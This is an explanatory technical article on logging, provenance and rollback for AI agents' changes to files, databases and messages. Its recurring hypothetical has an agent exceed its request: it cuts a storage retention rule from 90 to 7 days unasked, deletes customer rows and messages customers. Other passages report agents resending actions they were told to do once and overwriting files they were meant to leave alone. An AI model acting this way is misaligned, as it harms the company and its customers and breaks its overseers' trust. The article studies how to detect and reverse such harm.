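# Action logs and provenance tracking for reconstructing and reversing what an AI agent changed

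## What a record must contain before an agent's changes can be reversed

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. It reads a file, runs a command, and uses the output to choose its next step. Companies give agents write access to source code, databases, cloud accounts and messaging systems, and sooner or later an agent changes something it should have left alone. An action log is a time-ordered, append-only record of the agent's tool calls. A good log also records their effects, so that somebody can work out what changed and reverse it. The easiest record to keep, a list of the agent's commands, usually lacks the information needed to do this.

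### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A model only produces text. A second program, the harness, runs the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) breaks the harness into four parts: the loop just described, an interface through which the model can observe and change its environment, management of what enters the model's limited context, and controls that do not depend on the model's compliance. Every tool call goes through the harness, so it is the obvious place to keep a log.

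A log of tool calls may not show what the calls changed. Agents often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the agent's side sends a structured "tools/call" request to a server. In an example from the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the request contains the name of a weather tool and a city, and the response contains a few lines of text and an error flag. A tool that deletes customer records could respond in the same form, with the word "done" and no error, and a log of the exchange would not show which records were deleted.

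How much a call reveals also depends on the tool. A call to a file-editing tool identifies the file and includes the new text. A call to a command shell holds only a string, which may start a program that affects anything on the machine. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools with defined arguments, while Mini-SWE-agent, a research system of about 100 lines, gives the model only a shell.

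### An agent merges some customers

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate customers in its database. The agent makes five calls.

| Call | What changed | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit dedupe.py | One script | 1 |
| Run "make clean-data" | Three export files gone, config.yaml rewritten | 4 |
| Update the customer table | 40 rows marked as merged, 12 rows deleted | 52 |
| Change a storage bucket's settings | Retention rule cut from 90 days to 7 | 1 |
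| Send messages | 12 customers contacted | 12 |
| **Total** | | **70** |

The three export files were untracked, meaning the company's version control system had never held a copy. The retention rule sets how long the bucket keeps a file before deleting it.

Before anyone notices a problem, a colleague edits 2 of the 40 merged rows, and a new customer signs up with the email address of one of the deleted customers. Overnight, a scheduled job copies the customer table into a report.

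### What the company asked for, what the agent called, what changed

An investigator who arrives the next morning needs to find out what the company asked for, which calls the agent made, and what changed. Here, the request was one sentence, the agent made five calls, and there were 70 changes. This information comes from different records.

Reviewers can compare the agent's actions with the request to judge whether it overstepped, for instance by shortening a retention rule when nobody asked it to. The list of calls shows when the agent acted and on which systems. Reversing the changes requires the change set, the complete list of what each action altered, because a repair works on files, rows, settings and messages, not on the request or the calls.

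It is hard to work out the change set from the calls afterwards. The command "make clean-data" doesn't list the four files it affected. Its instructions are in a separate file, which may have changed since, and if they delete everything in a folder, the files deleted depended on what was in the folder that day. Similarly, the database call may have picked out duplicates by a condition, such as two rows with the same phone number, and that condition will match different rows now that the agent has merged some and deleted others.

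A log of the shell commands an agent issued can differ from what actually ran and changed the disk, because each command passes through several programs that can alter it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 47,828 recorded shell calls from developers' Windows sessions and checked what each program would have received, without running the commands again. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. These figures cover one tool on one operating system, but Yang and colleagues found altered calls in all ten harnesses they measured.

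Some designs, such as *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, treat a run as a series of distinct events, with separate entries for tool invocations, changes of state and effects on the outside world. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, lists what a record of a tool call must include: the tool, its schema (the definition of its inputs), the argument values, the result and whatever later used that result. That list is sensible for explaining an agent's conclusions, but a record with only those fields could not be used to restore customer data because it would not include the old values.

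*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that modify their own settings, gives a simple example. An agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new configuration contains only the new value, so the record must contain the old one. The record must also show that the setting existed before the change, because if the agent had created it, the right repair would be to delete it.

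### Why not just restore the backup?

The company probably has a snapshot of its database from the night before. Restoring the whole snapshot would bring back the 12 deleted customers and clear the 40 merge marks without needing a change set. But it would also erase the colleague's two edits and the new customer's account.

Targeted reversal means undoing selected changes while keeping everything people have done since. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two features for undoing an agent's work: a log with an undo button beside each reversible action, and periodic snapshots that allow a return to an earlier state.

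Sah and colleagues compared restoring a full snapshot with restoring only the changed values on 300 tasks in a simulated harness. Each task involved a change, a later legitimate change, and an attempt to undo only the first. An attempt succeeded if it removed the first change, kept the later one and disturbed nothing else. Restoring a full snapshot succeeded in 0 of 300 tasks, because the snapshot predated the later change and restoring it erased both. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 when the later change affected different values. It also needed less storage, about 178 bytes per task compared with 1,165 for the snapshot.

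The same method dropped to 159 of 300 when both changes were in the same structure, such as a single list of processing steps. If the saved value is the whole list, restoring it discards anything added to the list since. The colleague's two edits raise the same problem because they are in rows the agent had already changed.

These were tiny synthetic states, and the successful method started with a list of exactly which values the earlier change had touched. In a real incident, that list is often missing. A company that has it can combine the two approaches by restoring the 12 deleted rows from last night's backup and leaving the rest of the database alone. Without the list, nobody can tell which rows in the backup to restore.

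### Three conditions for exact restoration

Even a complete change set may not be enough to reverse a change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the prior state exactly. The prior state must have been recorded in full. The actor restoring it must already be able to write it back without another person stepping in. And no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet only the first condition. A log doesn't give the actor permission to write the old state back, and a customer may already have read a message the agent sent.

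The record must contain the **prior state** of whatever the agent changed. Some harnesses save a file's contents before each edit, as *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, which would make the edit to dedupe.py easy to reverse. The three export files are harder to restore because they were never in version control, and Claude Code's rewind feature would not have helped, since it excludes files that shell commands modify. Version control has the last committed version of config.yaml, but that may not be the version that was on disk. Reversing the change to the 52 database rows requires each row's old values (its before-image, in database terms), which the text of the command does not contain.

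The retention rule's prior state is just the number 90, which is easy to record. But once the shorter rule takes effect, the bucket can start deleting files between 7 and 90 days old, and setting the number back to 90 prevents further deletions without recovering those files. The deletions aren't among the 70 changes either, because they result from one of those changes and happen later, without a tool call.

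**Permission to write it back.** A database account that may update and delete rows may not have the right to insert them, so the agent that deleted 12 customers may be unable to restore them. If the company responds to the incident by revoking the agent's access, the agent can restore nothing, and recovery depends on what the administrator can do. If another customer now uses a deleted customer's e-mail address and the database allows only one account per address, it will reject the deleted row whoever submits it, and a person has to decide which customer keeps the address.

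**No outside contact.** The 12 messages fail this condition, whatever the log contains. Waghmare and Sufi class an intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored copy. Only compensation is possible, meaning a new action that offsets the old one, such as a correction or an apology. If the address was free only because the agent had deleted its owner's record, the new customer has also relied on the agent's change, presumably without knowing it.

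The colleague and the nightly report are less clear cases. Both are inside the company, and whether the report counts depends on who receives it. Waghmare and Sufi found in their file and database experiments that returning to the starting state can destroy later work, so they treat protecting that work as a separate requirement.

With a perfect record, someone with the right permissions could reverse 55 of the 70 changes exactly, assuming that the report has stayed in the company and the bucket hasn't yet deleted anything. The other 15 are the 12 messages, the 2 rows that the colleague has edited and the 1 deleted row whose address now belongs to someone else. With only the text of the five calls, they could reverse far fewer.

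Waghmare and Sufi built these conditions into a scale with five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They applied it to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. By their draft labels, 203 of the tools change something, and of those, 31 are restorable and 115 are irreversible. These labels are open to argument. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 2 of the resulting 148 ratings were "restorable". The disagreements came partly from what to assume about outside observers and about who can perform the recovery, the two conditions that a log can't satisfy and that also seem hard to judge.

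### How rarely agent research deals with rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session to the next, and labels each work by what it does with that information. Retrieving the information comes up in 269 works, writing it in 200, and a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27.

That figure covers three different operations. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a fact in its memory. Workflow rollback compensates for a multi-step task that was only partly completed. External-effect rollback undoes a side effect that has already occurred, such as a payment or a deletion.

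All 70 changes in the customer example are external effects by the time anybody investigates. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version on request. Here, it would make the agent behave as though it had never merged any customers, but the 12 rows would still be missing. Workflow rollback, which *Cordon* offers, would have helped more if the agent had stopped after its third call, when the database had changed but the messages had not been sent. Ding and colleagues give no separate count for external effects but consider them the rarest of the three.

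The 27 is an estimate. When a second person relabelled 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback. But only a very large error would close the gap with 269, and most of the search rounds targeted governance topics, including rollback. Ding and colleagues also found no work in the collection that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. Their search ended in June 2026. *EvoUndo* and *Can You Undo It?*, which came out later, do measure recovery, on small artificial test cases.

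According to Ding and colleagues, rollback relies on a link from each action to the stored records that prompted it. A system that doesn't save this link when it acts can't trace the action back to those records later. The system must also save old values before changing or deleting them. Once "make clean-data" has run, for example, it is too late to record what was in the three export files.

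## Choosing what each log entry stores: old values, commands or inverse operations

For decades, databases have saved old values before changing data, because a power failure can stop a transaction (a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all) halfway through. Some newer databases log only the commands, which adds less overhead. Logging an agent's actions is harder than either, because someone may need to undo a change long after it succeeded.

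### How databases undo a change

The best-known method is ARIES, developed at IBM. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a log whose records contain undo information, redo information or both. If a transaction changes a customer's status from "active" to "merged", the undo information is "active" and the redo information is "merged". A record can also store an operation, such as adding 5 to a field, which the database undoes by subtracting 5.

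Databases need to log both redo and undo information because they change data in memory first and copy it to disk later. After a crash, the disk may lack changes from a finished transaction, which the database must redo. It may also contain changes from an unfinished one, which the database must undo. The ARIES recovery algorithm is based on three principles.

Write-ahead logging matters most for agents. The database must put a change's undo information in permanent storage before it overwrites the old data there, so a copy of the old value always exists. It also can't treat a transaction as complete until the redo information for all its changes is in permanent storage.

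ARIES also repeats history after a crash. The database reads the log to find the unfinished transactions, then reapplies every logged change that is missing from disk, including changes from those transactions. Once it has restored the data to its state at the crash, it undoes the unfinished transactions, newest change first. Each page of data carries the number of the last log record applied to it, so the database can tell whether a change is already there and avoid adding the 5 twice.

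ARIES also logs each undo it performs. Suppose a transaction makes changes 1, 2 and 3, and the database undoes change 3. It writes a compensation log record that describes the undo and points to change 2 as the next one to undo. If the database then crashes, it follows the pointer after restarting and continues with change 2. It never undoes a compensation record. Mohan and colleagues report that several other products could undo the same change more than once, or reverse an earlier undo, and that this caused severe problems for customers.

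The same kind of record would help repair an agent's changes. Suppose a script restoring the 52 customer rows stops after row 30. Whoever restarts it needs to know where it stopped, because a colleague may have edited row 12 since the script restored it, and restoring the row again would erase that edit.

ARIES wouldn't reverse the agent's merge, though, because it undoes transactions that never finished, and the agent's finished normally. The old values may still be in the database's log files, or in a change stream if the database publishes one, but it can discard old log records once it no longer needs them for its own recovery.

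### Logging only the commands

A command log stores the instruction without the values it overwrote. *Rethinking main memory OLTP recovery* (Malviya, Weisberg and colleagues, 2014) proposed command logging for databases that keep all their data in memory and run thousands of transactions a second. At that speed, ARIES-style logging takes up a noticeable share of running time.

They tested the idea in VoltDB, where each transaction is a stored procedure, a program saved in the database under a name. The log entry needs only that name and the parameters. VoltDB's documentation, *Command Logging and Recovery*, describes this as logging "the invocations, not the consequences". To recover from a crash, the database loads its latest snapshot and runs the logged commands again.

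*Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases* (Malviya, 2012), an earlier MIT thesis on the same work, gives detailed measurements for two benchmarks, Voter and TPC-C. Voter simulates a phone vote and adds one row per transaction. TPC-C simulates order processing, and its transactions can change many rows.

| Command logging compared with ARIES | Voter | TPC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput | 1.2 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
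| Time to replay the log | 5 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Command log entry | 55 bytes per transaction | 50 to 170 bytes per transaction |
| ARIES log entry | 81 bytes per row | 70 to 240 bytes per row |

Much of the difference in throughput came from building the log entries rather than writing them to disk. When Malviya cut the ARIES entries to 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, which made the log useless for recovery, throughput rose only slightly.

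Command logging's speed advantage also shrinks as transactions get longer. With 1 millisecond of extra computation in each transaction, ARIES came within 5% of command logging on Voter and within 12% on TPC-C. With 10 milliseconds, the gap was 2% or less. An agent's transactions last far longer, from seconds to minutes according to Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *CoAgent*, a system that lets several agents work on the same data. So the speed argument for command logging barely applies to agents.

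A command log can also only be replayed forwards. If a VoltDB transaction fails partway, the database undoes it using a list of compensating actions in memory, but it discards that list when the transaction ends. In principle, a company could remove an agent's change by restoring a snapshot and replaying every command except the agent's. It would need everybody's commands since the snapshot, but VoltDB deletes log entries once a newer snapshot covers them. Each command would also have to work properly without the agent's change. Replaying the agent's own commands could send the same 12 messages to customers again.

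### Which commands can run backwards

Some commands contain enough information to reverse them. Suppose an agent runs "UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.1", which raises every price by 10%. A price of $9.99 becomes $10.99 after rounding to the nearest cent, and dividing by 1.1 and rounding again gives $9.99. This works for any price in whole cents, because dividing by 1.1 shrinks the rounding error. A 20% cut can't be reversed this way, because it turns both $10.02 and $10.03 into $8.02.

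Even for the price rise, the command alone may not be enough to undo the change. If the rise applied only to products under $10, the product that used to cost $9.99 no longer matches the condition, so the log also needs a list of the affected rows. And if a colleague has since set the price to $12, dividing by 1.1 gives $10.91, a price nobody chose.

The command "UPDATE customers SET status = 'merged'", run on 40 rows, replaces every status with the same value. Some of those customers may have been "active" and others "trial" or "closed", and their old statuses can't be calculated from "merged".

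Storing the operation is better than storing the old value when later additions to the same number must be kept. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 5 loyalty points to an account with 100, and the customer then earns 3 more. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the 3 earned points, whereas subtracting 5 from the current 108 gives the correct 103. Mohan and colleagues allow for this in ARIES, where a record of an addition or subtraction needs only the type of operation and the amount.

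### Four designs and what they cost

An entry can store the command alone, the old values (the before-image), both the old and new values (the before-image and after-image), or a precomputed inverse operation. The sizes here assume 170 bytes for a command and 240 bytes for a saved row, the largest entries in Malviya's TPC-C tests; the 240-byte figure is for a customer table. The 52 before-images then take 52 × 240 = 12,480 bytes. Only the 40 updated rows have after-images, since the other 12 rows no longer exist, so storing both takes (52 + 40) × 240 = 22,080 bytes.

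For the large file, suppose the agent changes one line in a 2 GB export.

| Entry stores | 52 rows | 2 GB file | What it can reverse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 0.2 kB | Under 1 kB | Changes whose arithmetic runs backwards | The command overwrote or deleted values |
| Before-image | 12.5 kB | 2 GB | Anything copied in time | Restoring it can erase later edits |
| Before- and after-image | 22.1 kB | 4 GB | The same, with a check for later edits | Large files use a lot of storage |
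| Precomputed inverse | About 12.5 kB | Under 1 kB | Whatever the inverse covers | It misses a side effect, or the data has changed since |

The choice hardly matters for database rows, because a thousand merges like this one would produce only about 12.5 MB of before-images. Large files can require much more storage. An inverse for the one-line edit is tiny because it needs only the old line and its position, but if the agent deletes the file, the inverse has to include all 2 GB.

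Storing both the before-image and the after-image of each edit doesn't have to double the storage needed if an agent edits the same file repeatedly, because the after-image of one edit is the before-image of the next. Ten edits to a 2 GB file produce 11 versions, which take up 22 GB if the log stores each version once, compared with 40 GB if every entry has its own two copies.

*Before-images* only help if the system takes them at the right time. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, copies a file or database record before any action that it classifies as destructive, so a misclassified action can leave no copy. For example, "make clean-data" doesn't obviously delete anything, and if the system classifies it as harmless, there will be no copy of the three export files.

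Comparing an object's current state with its *after-image*, the state the agent left it in, shows whether anyone has changed it since. If the two match, it is probably safe to restore the old state. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, is enough for this check and takes only about 32 bytes. Merging the old version with someone's later edits requires the full text, not just a hash. When Waghmare and Sufi tried a merge on small text files, it kept later edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

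An inverse operation can look complete but fail to restore the earlier state exactly. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with SQLite, a small database engine, the inverse of creating a table was deleting it, but if the table used automatic numbering, this left an extra internal table in the database. In Git, the version control system, the documented way to undo a commit failed to restore the state of a merge in progress.

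It therefore helps to record how good an inverse is. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) grade each tool's inverse by hand. An exact inverse scores *w*, the grader's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under a stated condition also scores *w* if that condition holds. An inverse that loses something, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores *w* × (1 − loss). For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 give a score of 0.72, and POLAR would refuse the call because its threshold is 0.80. Irreversible actions score 0, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

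Refusing calls can hurt task performance. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task area that Kang and colleagues tested. They also call the inverse sequence a hypothesis, since a good grade doesn't prove that the recovery will work.

### Preparing the inverse before the call

CoAgent needs inverses because its agents work at the same time, and one agent's change sometimes lands before another that should have come first. CoAgent then undoes the changes and reapplies them in the right order. Every tool that can be undone has three parts. For DROP DATABASE, the command that deletes a whole database, they work as follows:

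1. "Prepare" runs immediately before the change and saves everything the inverse will need in a temporary folder. Here, that is a dump of the database's structure and rows.
2. "Exec" deletes the database.
3. "Reverse" is a self-contained script that rebuilds the database from the dump. CoAgent can run it without asking the model.

The dump has to come first because the command contains only the database's name. Other tools need to save much less. For example, "prepare" saves one number so that a change in how many copies of a program are running can be reversed.

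When developers register a tool that has no inverse, such as one that sends external email or makes payments, they tag it as unrecoverable. CoAgent fixes an order among the agents at the start and blocks an unrecoverable call until every agent earlier in that order has finished, so no earlier agent can force an undo. The tag protects against conflicts between agents but not against one agent's bad decision, so an agent working alone could still message the 12 customers.

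CoAgent also clears the temporary folder when the session commits, because it never undoes anything after that. In the customer merge, nobody looked until the next morning, by which time the saved rows would have been gone. A company that wants to reverse finished work has to keep those files longer. A smaller gap is that if someone working outside CoAgent adds a row between "prepare" and "exec", the dump won't include it.

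Writing three-part tools by hand for everything an agent does in a shell would take a lot of work. Lyu and colleagues gave the job to a second agent, ToolSmith, which can read the target system but not change it. Across 71 tasks on a test server cluster, ToolSmith built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all 12 had a reverse script that could run. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents with a plain shell completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools steering agents towards likely faults, so it isn't evidence that undo helped.

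### Should the model work out the reversal itself?

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) use ordinary code to clean up after a failure, rather than giving the model the log and asking it to do so. They argue that the model is likely to make mistakes because it has to work out what happened from a conversation that gets longer and more confusing with each failure and retry.

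RAC logs each tool call as pending, then updates the entry with the result. If a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative tool. If that doesn't work, it goes back through the completed calls, latest first, and runs the compensating tool for each. It undoes "book_flight", for example, by running "cancel_flight" with the confirmation number from the logged response. Developers can declare these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP definition. If they haven't, RAC uses a model to find them.

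On simulated customer service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases and 100% of retail cases, compared with 82% and 90% for a plain agent. SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its undo steps in advance, did about as well as RAC, at 97% and 98%. (Perera's team had to repair SagaLLM's code before it would run.) The differences were larger when failures occurred that the task description hadn't mentioned:

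| Successful runs | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With three runs per cell, these results are only suggestive. The flight task is the best test of reversal because the agent must cancel two successful bookings. RAC's result on that task did not persist when Perera and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, and RAC failed all three runs. With the same change, the plain agent went from 0 to 3 successes on permanent machine failures.

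In these tests, RAC by default also relied on a model to choose the compensating tools, so the results don't show how well it would do without improvisation. RAC with hand-written pairs handled both kinds of machine failure, but Perera and colleagues report no such runs for the flight task.

RAC would have trouble with the customer merge in any case. None of the five calls failed, so the rollback would have started only if someone had defined a check that caught the mistake. RAC also takes the inputs for a compensating call from earlier inputs and outputs, so it could set a customer's status back to "trial" only if a logged response happened to include that word. If it can't find a compensating tool, RAC handles the original call as if it had no side effects. This avoids an error every time a program prints a line of text, but it could also lead RAC to treat a message to a customer as harmless.

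An agent's log can have both CoAgent's "prepare" step, which fills the gap in RAC's log, and RAC's declared pairs, which would let an ordinary program carry out the reversal.

### A minimal log entry

Each entry should describe one changed object, so the database call in the customer merge produces 52 entries with the same call number. Here is the entry for one of the deleted customers.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
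|---|---|---|
| Run | An identifier for the agent's whole task | Run 412 |
| Call | The tool call's number and exact arguments | Call 3, with the full SQL text |
| Actor | The account used, and who it was acting for | Database account "crm-agent", for the sales team |
| Object | The full name of what changed | Customer table, row 1187 |
| Prior version or hash | An identifier for the old state, or "absent" | Hash of the old row |
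| Before-image reference | Where the saved copy is | Backup store, item 88213 |
| Result | Whether the call worked, and the new version or hash | Succeeded, row now absent |
| Inverse | The operation that restores the old state, with its inputs | Insert the saved row |

The before-image field points to a saved copy because a 2 GB file is too large to store in a log entry, and the copy may contain passwords or personal data that need tighter access controls. The hash lets an investigator check that the saved copy is the right one.

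Before making a call, the harness should log everything except the result and wait for confirmation that the saved copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi have a similar rule that a saved copy makes an action count as restorable only if the system confirms the copy before the action. Because the log is append-only, the result goes into a second record with the same call number. If the harness crashes between the two records, the investigator can compare the object's current hash with its prior hash. If they match, the change probably never happened.

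The inverse field should never be blank, because a blank could mean "irreversible", "not needed" or "unknown". RAC shows the danger of treating an unknown inverse as a sign that nothing needs undoing. When somebody runs an inverse, the reversal gets its own entry, which points to the one it reversed, much like a compensation record in ARIES.

The harness can fill in all of these fields when a tool edits a named file or row. When the agent runs "make clean-data", the harness can fill in the run, the call and the actor, but not the object, because the command doesn't name the files it changes.

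## Logging intent before acting: event-sourced agents

A harness that uses the minimal log entry writes most of it before the call and adds the result afterwards. Some agent systems go further and make the log the authoritative record, computing the agent's current state from it. Programmers call this design event sourcing. An event-sourced agent is easy to return to an earlier point in its run, but doing so doesn't restore a deleted database row or take back a message.

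### Computing state from a list of events

Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, gave an early description of the pattern. An application stores every change to its state as an event and keeps the events in order. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, writes the current state as

project(L) = fold(evolve, S₀, L)

Here L is the list of events e₁ to eₙ, S₀ is the starting state, and "evolve" is a function that takes a state and an event and returns the next state. The fold applies "evolve" to each event in order, so S₁ = evolve(S₀, e₁), S₂ = evolve(S₁, e₂), and so on up to the current state, Sₙ. Because "evolve" can depend only on the state and the event, applying the same list from S₀ always gives the same state.

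Suppose a company stored its customers this way. One customer's events might be:

| Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer joins on a trial with 100 points | trial, 100 |
| 2. Agent changes status from "trial" to "merged" | merged, 100 |
| 3. Customer earns 3 points | merged, 103 |
| 4. Undo of event 2: status changes from "merged" to "trial" | trial, 103 |

The undo is a new event, and the customer keeps the 3 points. Event 2 stays in the list, so an investigator can still see the mistake and fold only the first two events to find the state just after it.

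Event 4 is possible because event 2 includes the old status. Fowler notes that an application can instead go back to an earlier snapshot and replay the events with the mistake corrected. Replaying only events 1 and 3 also gives "trial, 103". Replaying works because the list contains every change to the customer, whoever made it.

As with a command log, replaying events can repeat effects outside the application, such as sending an email. Fowler recommends routing all contact with an outside system through a piece of code called a gateway. During replay, the gateway blocks outgoing messages and answers queries with saved responses. An event from 5 December that used that day's exchange rate will then use the same rate when replayed on 20 December.

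### LogAct: the intention goes in first

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a design from Meta in which an agent's log drives its execution. Each entry has a position, a time and a type, such as "intention", "commit" or "result". An action goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes an action, and the harness appends the model's output and an intention, which contains the code to run.
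2. Checking programs can append votes on the intention. Another program then appends a commit or an abort.
3. If it is a commit, an executor runs the code and appends the result, which goes back to the model.

LogAct requires the intention to be in durable storage before the executor acts. Write-ahead logging has the same rule, but a LogAct intention can contain any program, such as "make clean-data", without the old values needed to undo it. For reversal, LogAct's log is therefore equivalent to a command log that also records results.

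The agent waits for each result before it acts again, so at most one intention can lack a result after a crash. The log doesn't show whether that action finished, stopped halfway or never started. LogAct doesn't rerun it automatically, because that could contact customers twice. Instead, the restarted executor appends a special result entry, which prompts the model to propose actions that inspect the environment and then finish or undo the interrupted work.

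Balakrishnan and colleagues explain why they couldn't simply adopt an existing recovery method:

| Method | How it recovers | Why it breaks for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Redoes or undoes logged changes | An action can be any program, with no defined undo |
| State machine replication | Several machines run the same commands on their own copies of the state | Agents act on a shared outside environment, and model outputs vary |
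| Checkpoints | Reloads a periodic snapshot | Nobody can snapshot the whole outside environment |
| Durable workflow | Reruns a predefined sequence of steps, reusing recorded results | The model chooses the steps as it goes, and nobody has written an undo for each |

One recovery test used an agent that computed checksums for 2,000 folders. The job usually took one or two minutes, but the eighth run passed a three-minute limit and was stopped with 1,184 folders done. A recovery agent read the intentions in the log, counted the lines in the output file and worked out that 816 folders were left. It also found that the original code was listing and sorting every file on a slow network drive. Inspection took about 31 seconds, and the agent then finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds with faster code.

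This was a single run of a task that was easy to recover from. A file already had a line for each finished folder, and repeating a checksum does no harm. The recovery agent also had to finish the job, not reverse it. If an agent had crashed while messaging the 12 customers, it would have needed a record at the mail service of which messages had gone out. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that this kind of recovery restores a clean state.

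### Going back to an earlier step

An event-sourced agent can also return to an earlier point when nothing has crashed. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores every model and tool response under a hash of the request. To fork a run, ActiveGraph copies the events up to a chosen point, rebuilds the agent's state using the saved responses, and continues with a new log. If a user changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model or tool calls. Nakajima does not claim that this improves task performance.

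A fork can start at any event, but it isn't always safe to continue from there. In the follow-up paper, Nakajima checked every possible fork point in 5,540 ActiveGraph logs, where the outside calls were requests to a model. The state could be rebuilt at all 317,296 points. At 36,251 of them, the fork fell between a request and its response, so continuing was unsafe. Another 120,969 were safe only if the new run reused the recorded responses instead of repeating the calls. The remaining 160,076 came before any outside call. None of the 121 forks that users had made came after an outside call, so there is little evidence about how such forks work in practice.

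*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the agent's workspace folder at every model call and tool call. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation from the log and the files from the saved copy. It returns recorded results for the earlier calls instead of running them again, so a message sent before the checkpoint isn't sent twice.

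The evaluation used 82 long engineering tasks, with three runs per method. An agent whose submission failed a check received feedback and could try again.

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
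| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models, although its lead over starting again with GPT-5.4 mini wasn't statistically significant.

One task shows why saved copies matter. The agent had to catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it was supposed to leave alone. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. AgentRewind restored the originals and ran the program again in the right mode.

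AgentRewind might also have recovered the customer company's three export files, if they were in the workspace and it hadn't classed them as caches or build output, which it doesn't save. But it restores only the workspace folder, and as with any full snapshot, restoring it would erase a colleague's later edits there. Like RAC, it also needs a trigger, which in the tests was a failed check.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon with similar limits. Rewinding adds a boundary record to the log, so the abandoned steps stay visible. It also restores the files whose edits the system had saved, but it doesn't undo web requests or code pushes to another server.

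### Replay is not reversal

Replaying a log rebuilds the agent's state but, like restoring its memory, doesn't change the customer table. The log determines the agent's state, but the table also depends on its starting contents and on changes the log doesn't record, including the colleague's two edits and the new customer's account. Balakrishnan and colleagues call a log and its environment consistent if running the logged actions on the starting environment would produce the current one. They first assume that only the agent changes the environment, then point out that other people and programs usually change it too.

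Even a complete list of everyone's changes would give only a computed copy of what the table should contain. Restoring the real table would still mean writing the old values back to it, which requires before-images. The 12 messages can still only be compensated for.

Rolling back an agent's conversation but not its environment can be worse than not rolling back. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but left the files as they were, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without a rollback. Changes from the abandoned attempt were still on disk, but the conversation no longer included the steps that had made them.

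### When nobody knows whether the action happened

A log can contain an intention without a result even if the agent didn't crash. For example, the agent might ask a mail service to send a message, and the request might time out. The service may never have received the request, may have sent the message but had its reply lost, or may still be processing the request.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests of these situations in simulated billing, mail, deployment and other services. The agents were told to perform each action exactly once. The table shows how often they repeated an action.

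| What happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeded, but the request timed out | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action succeeded, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| Request timed out, and the action happened later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. This works if the effect is already visible. But if the original request is still in progress, the agent sees no effect and sends another request, and both go through.

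Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it. A slow request looks exactly like a lost one until it takes effect, so a request that is slow enough will produce a duplicate. Waiting longer before checking helps but slows the task. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting up to an hour raised the share of exactly-once successes to 84%, with an average task time of about 50 simulated minutes.

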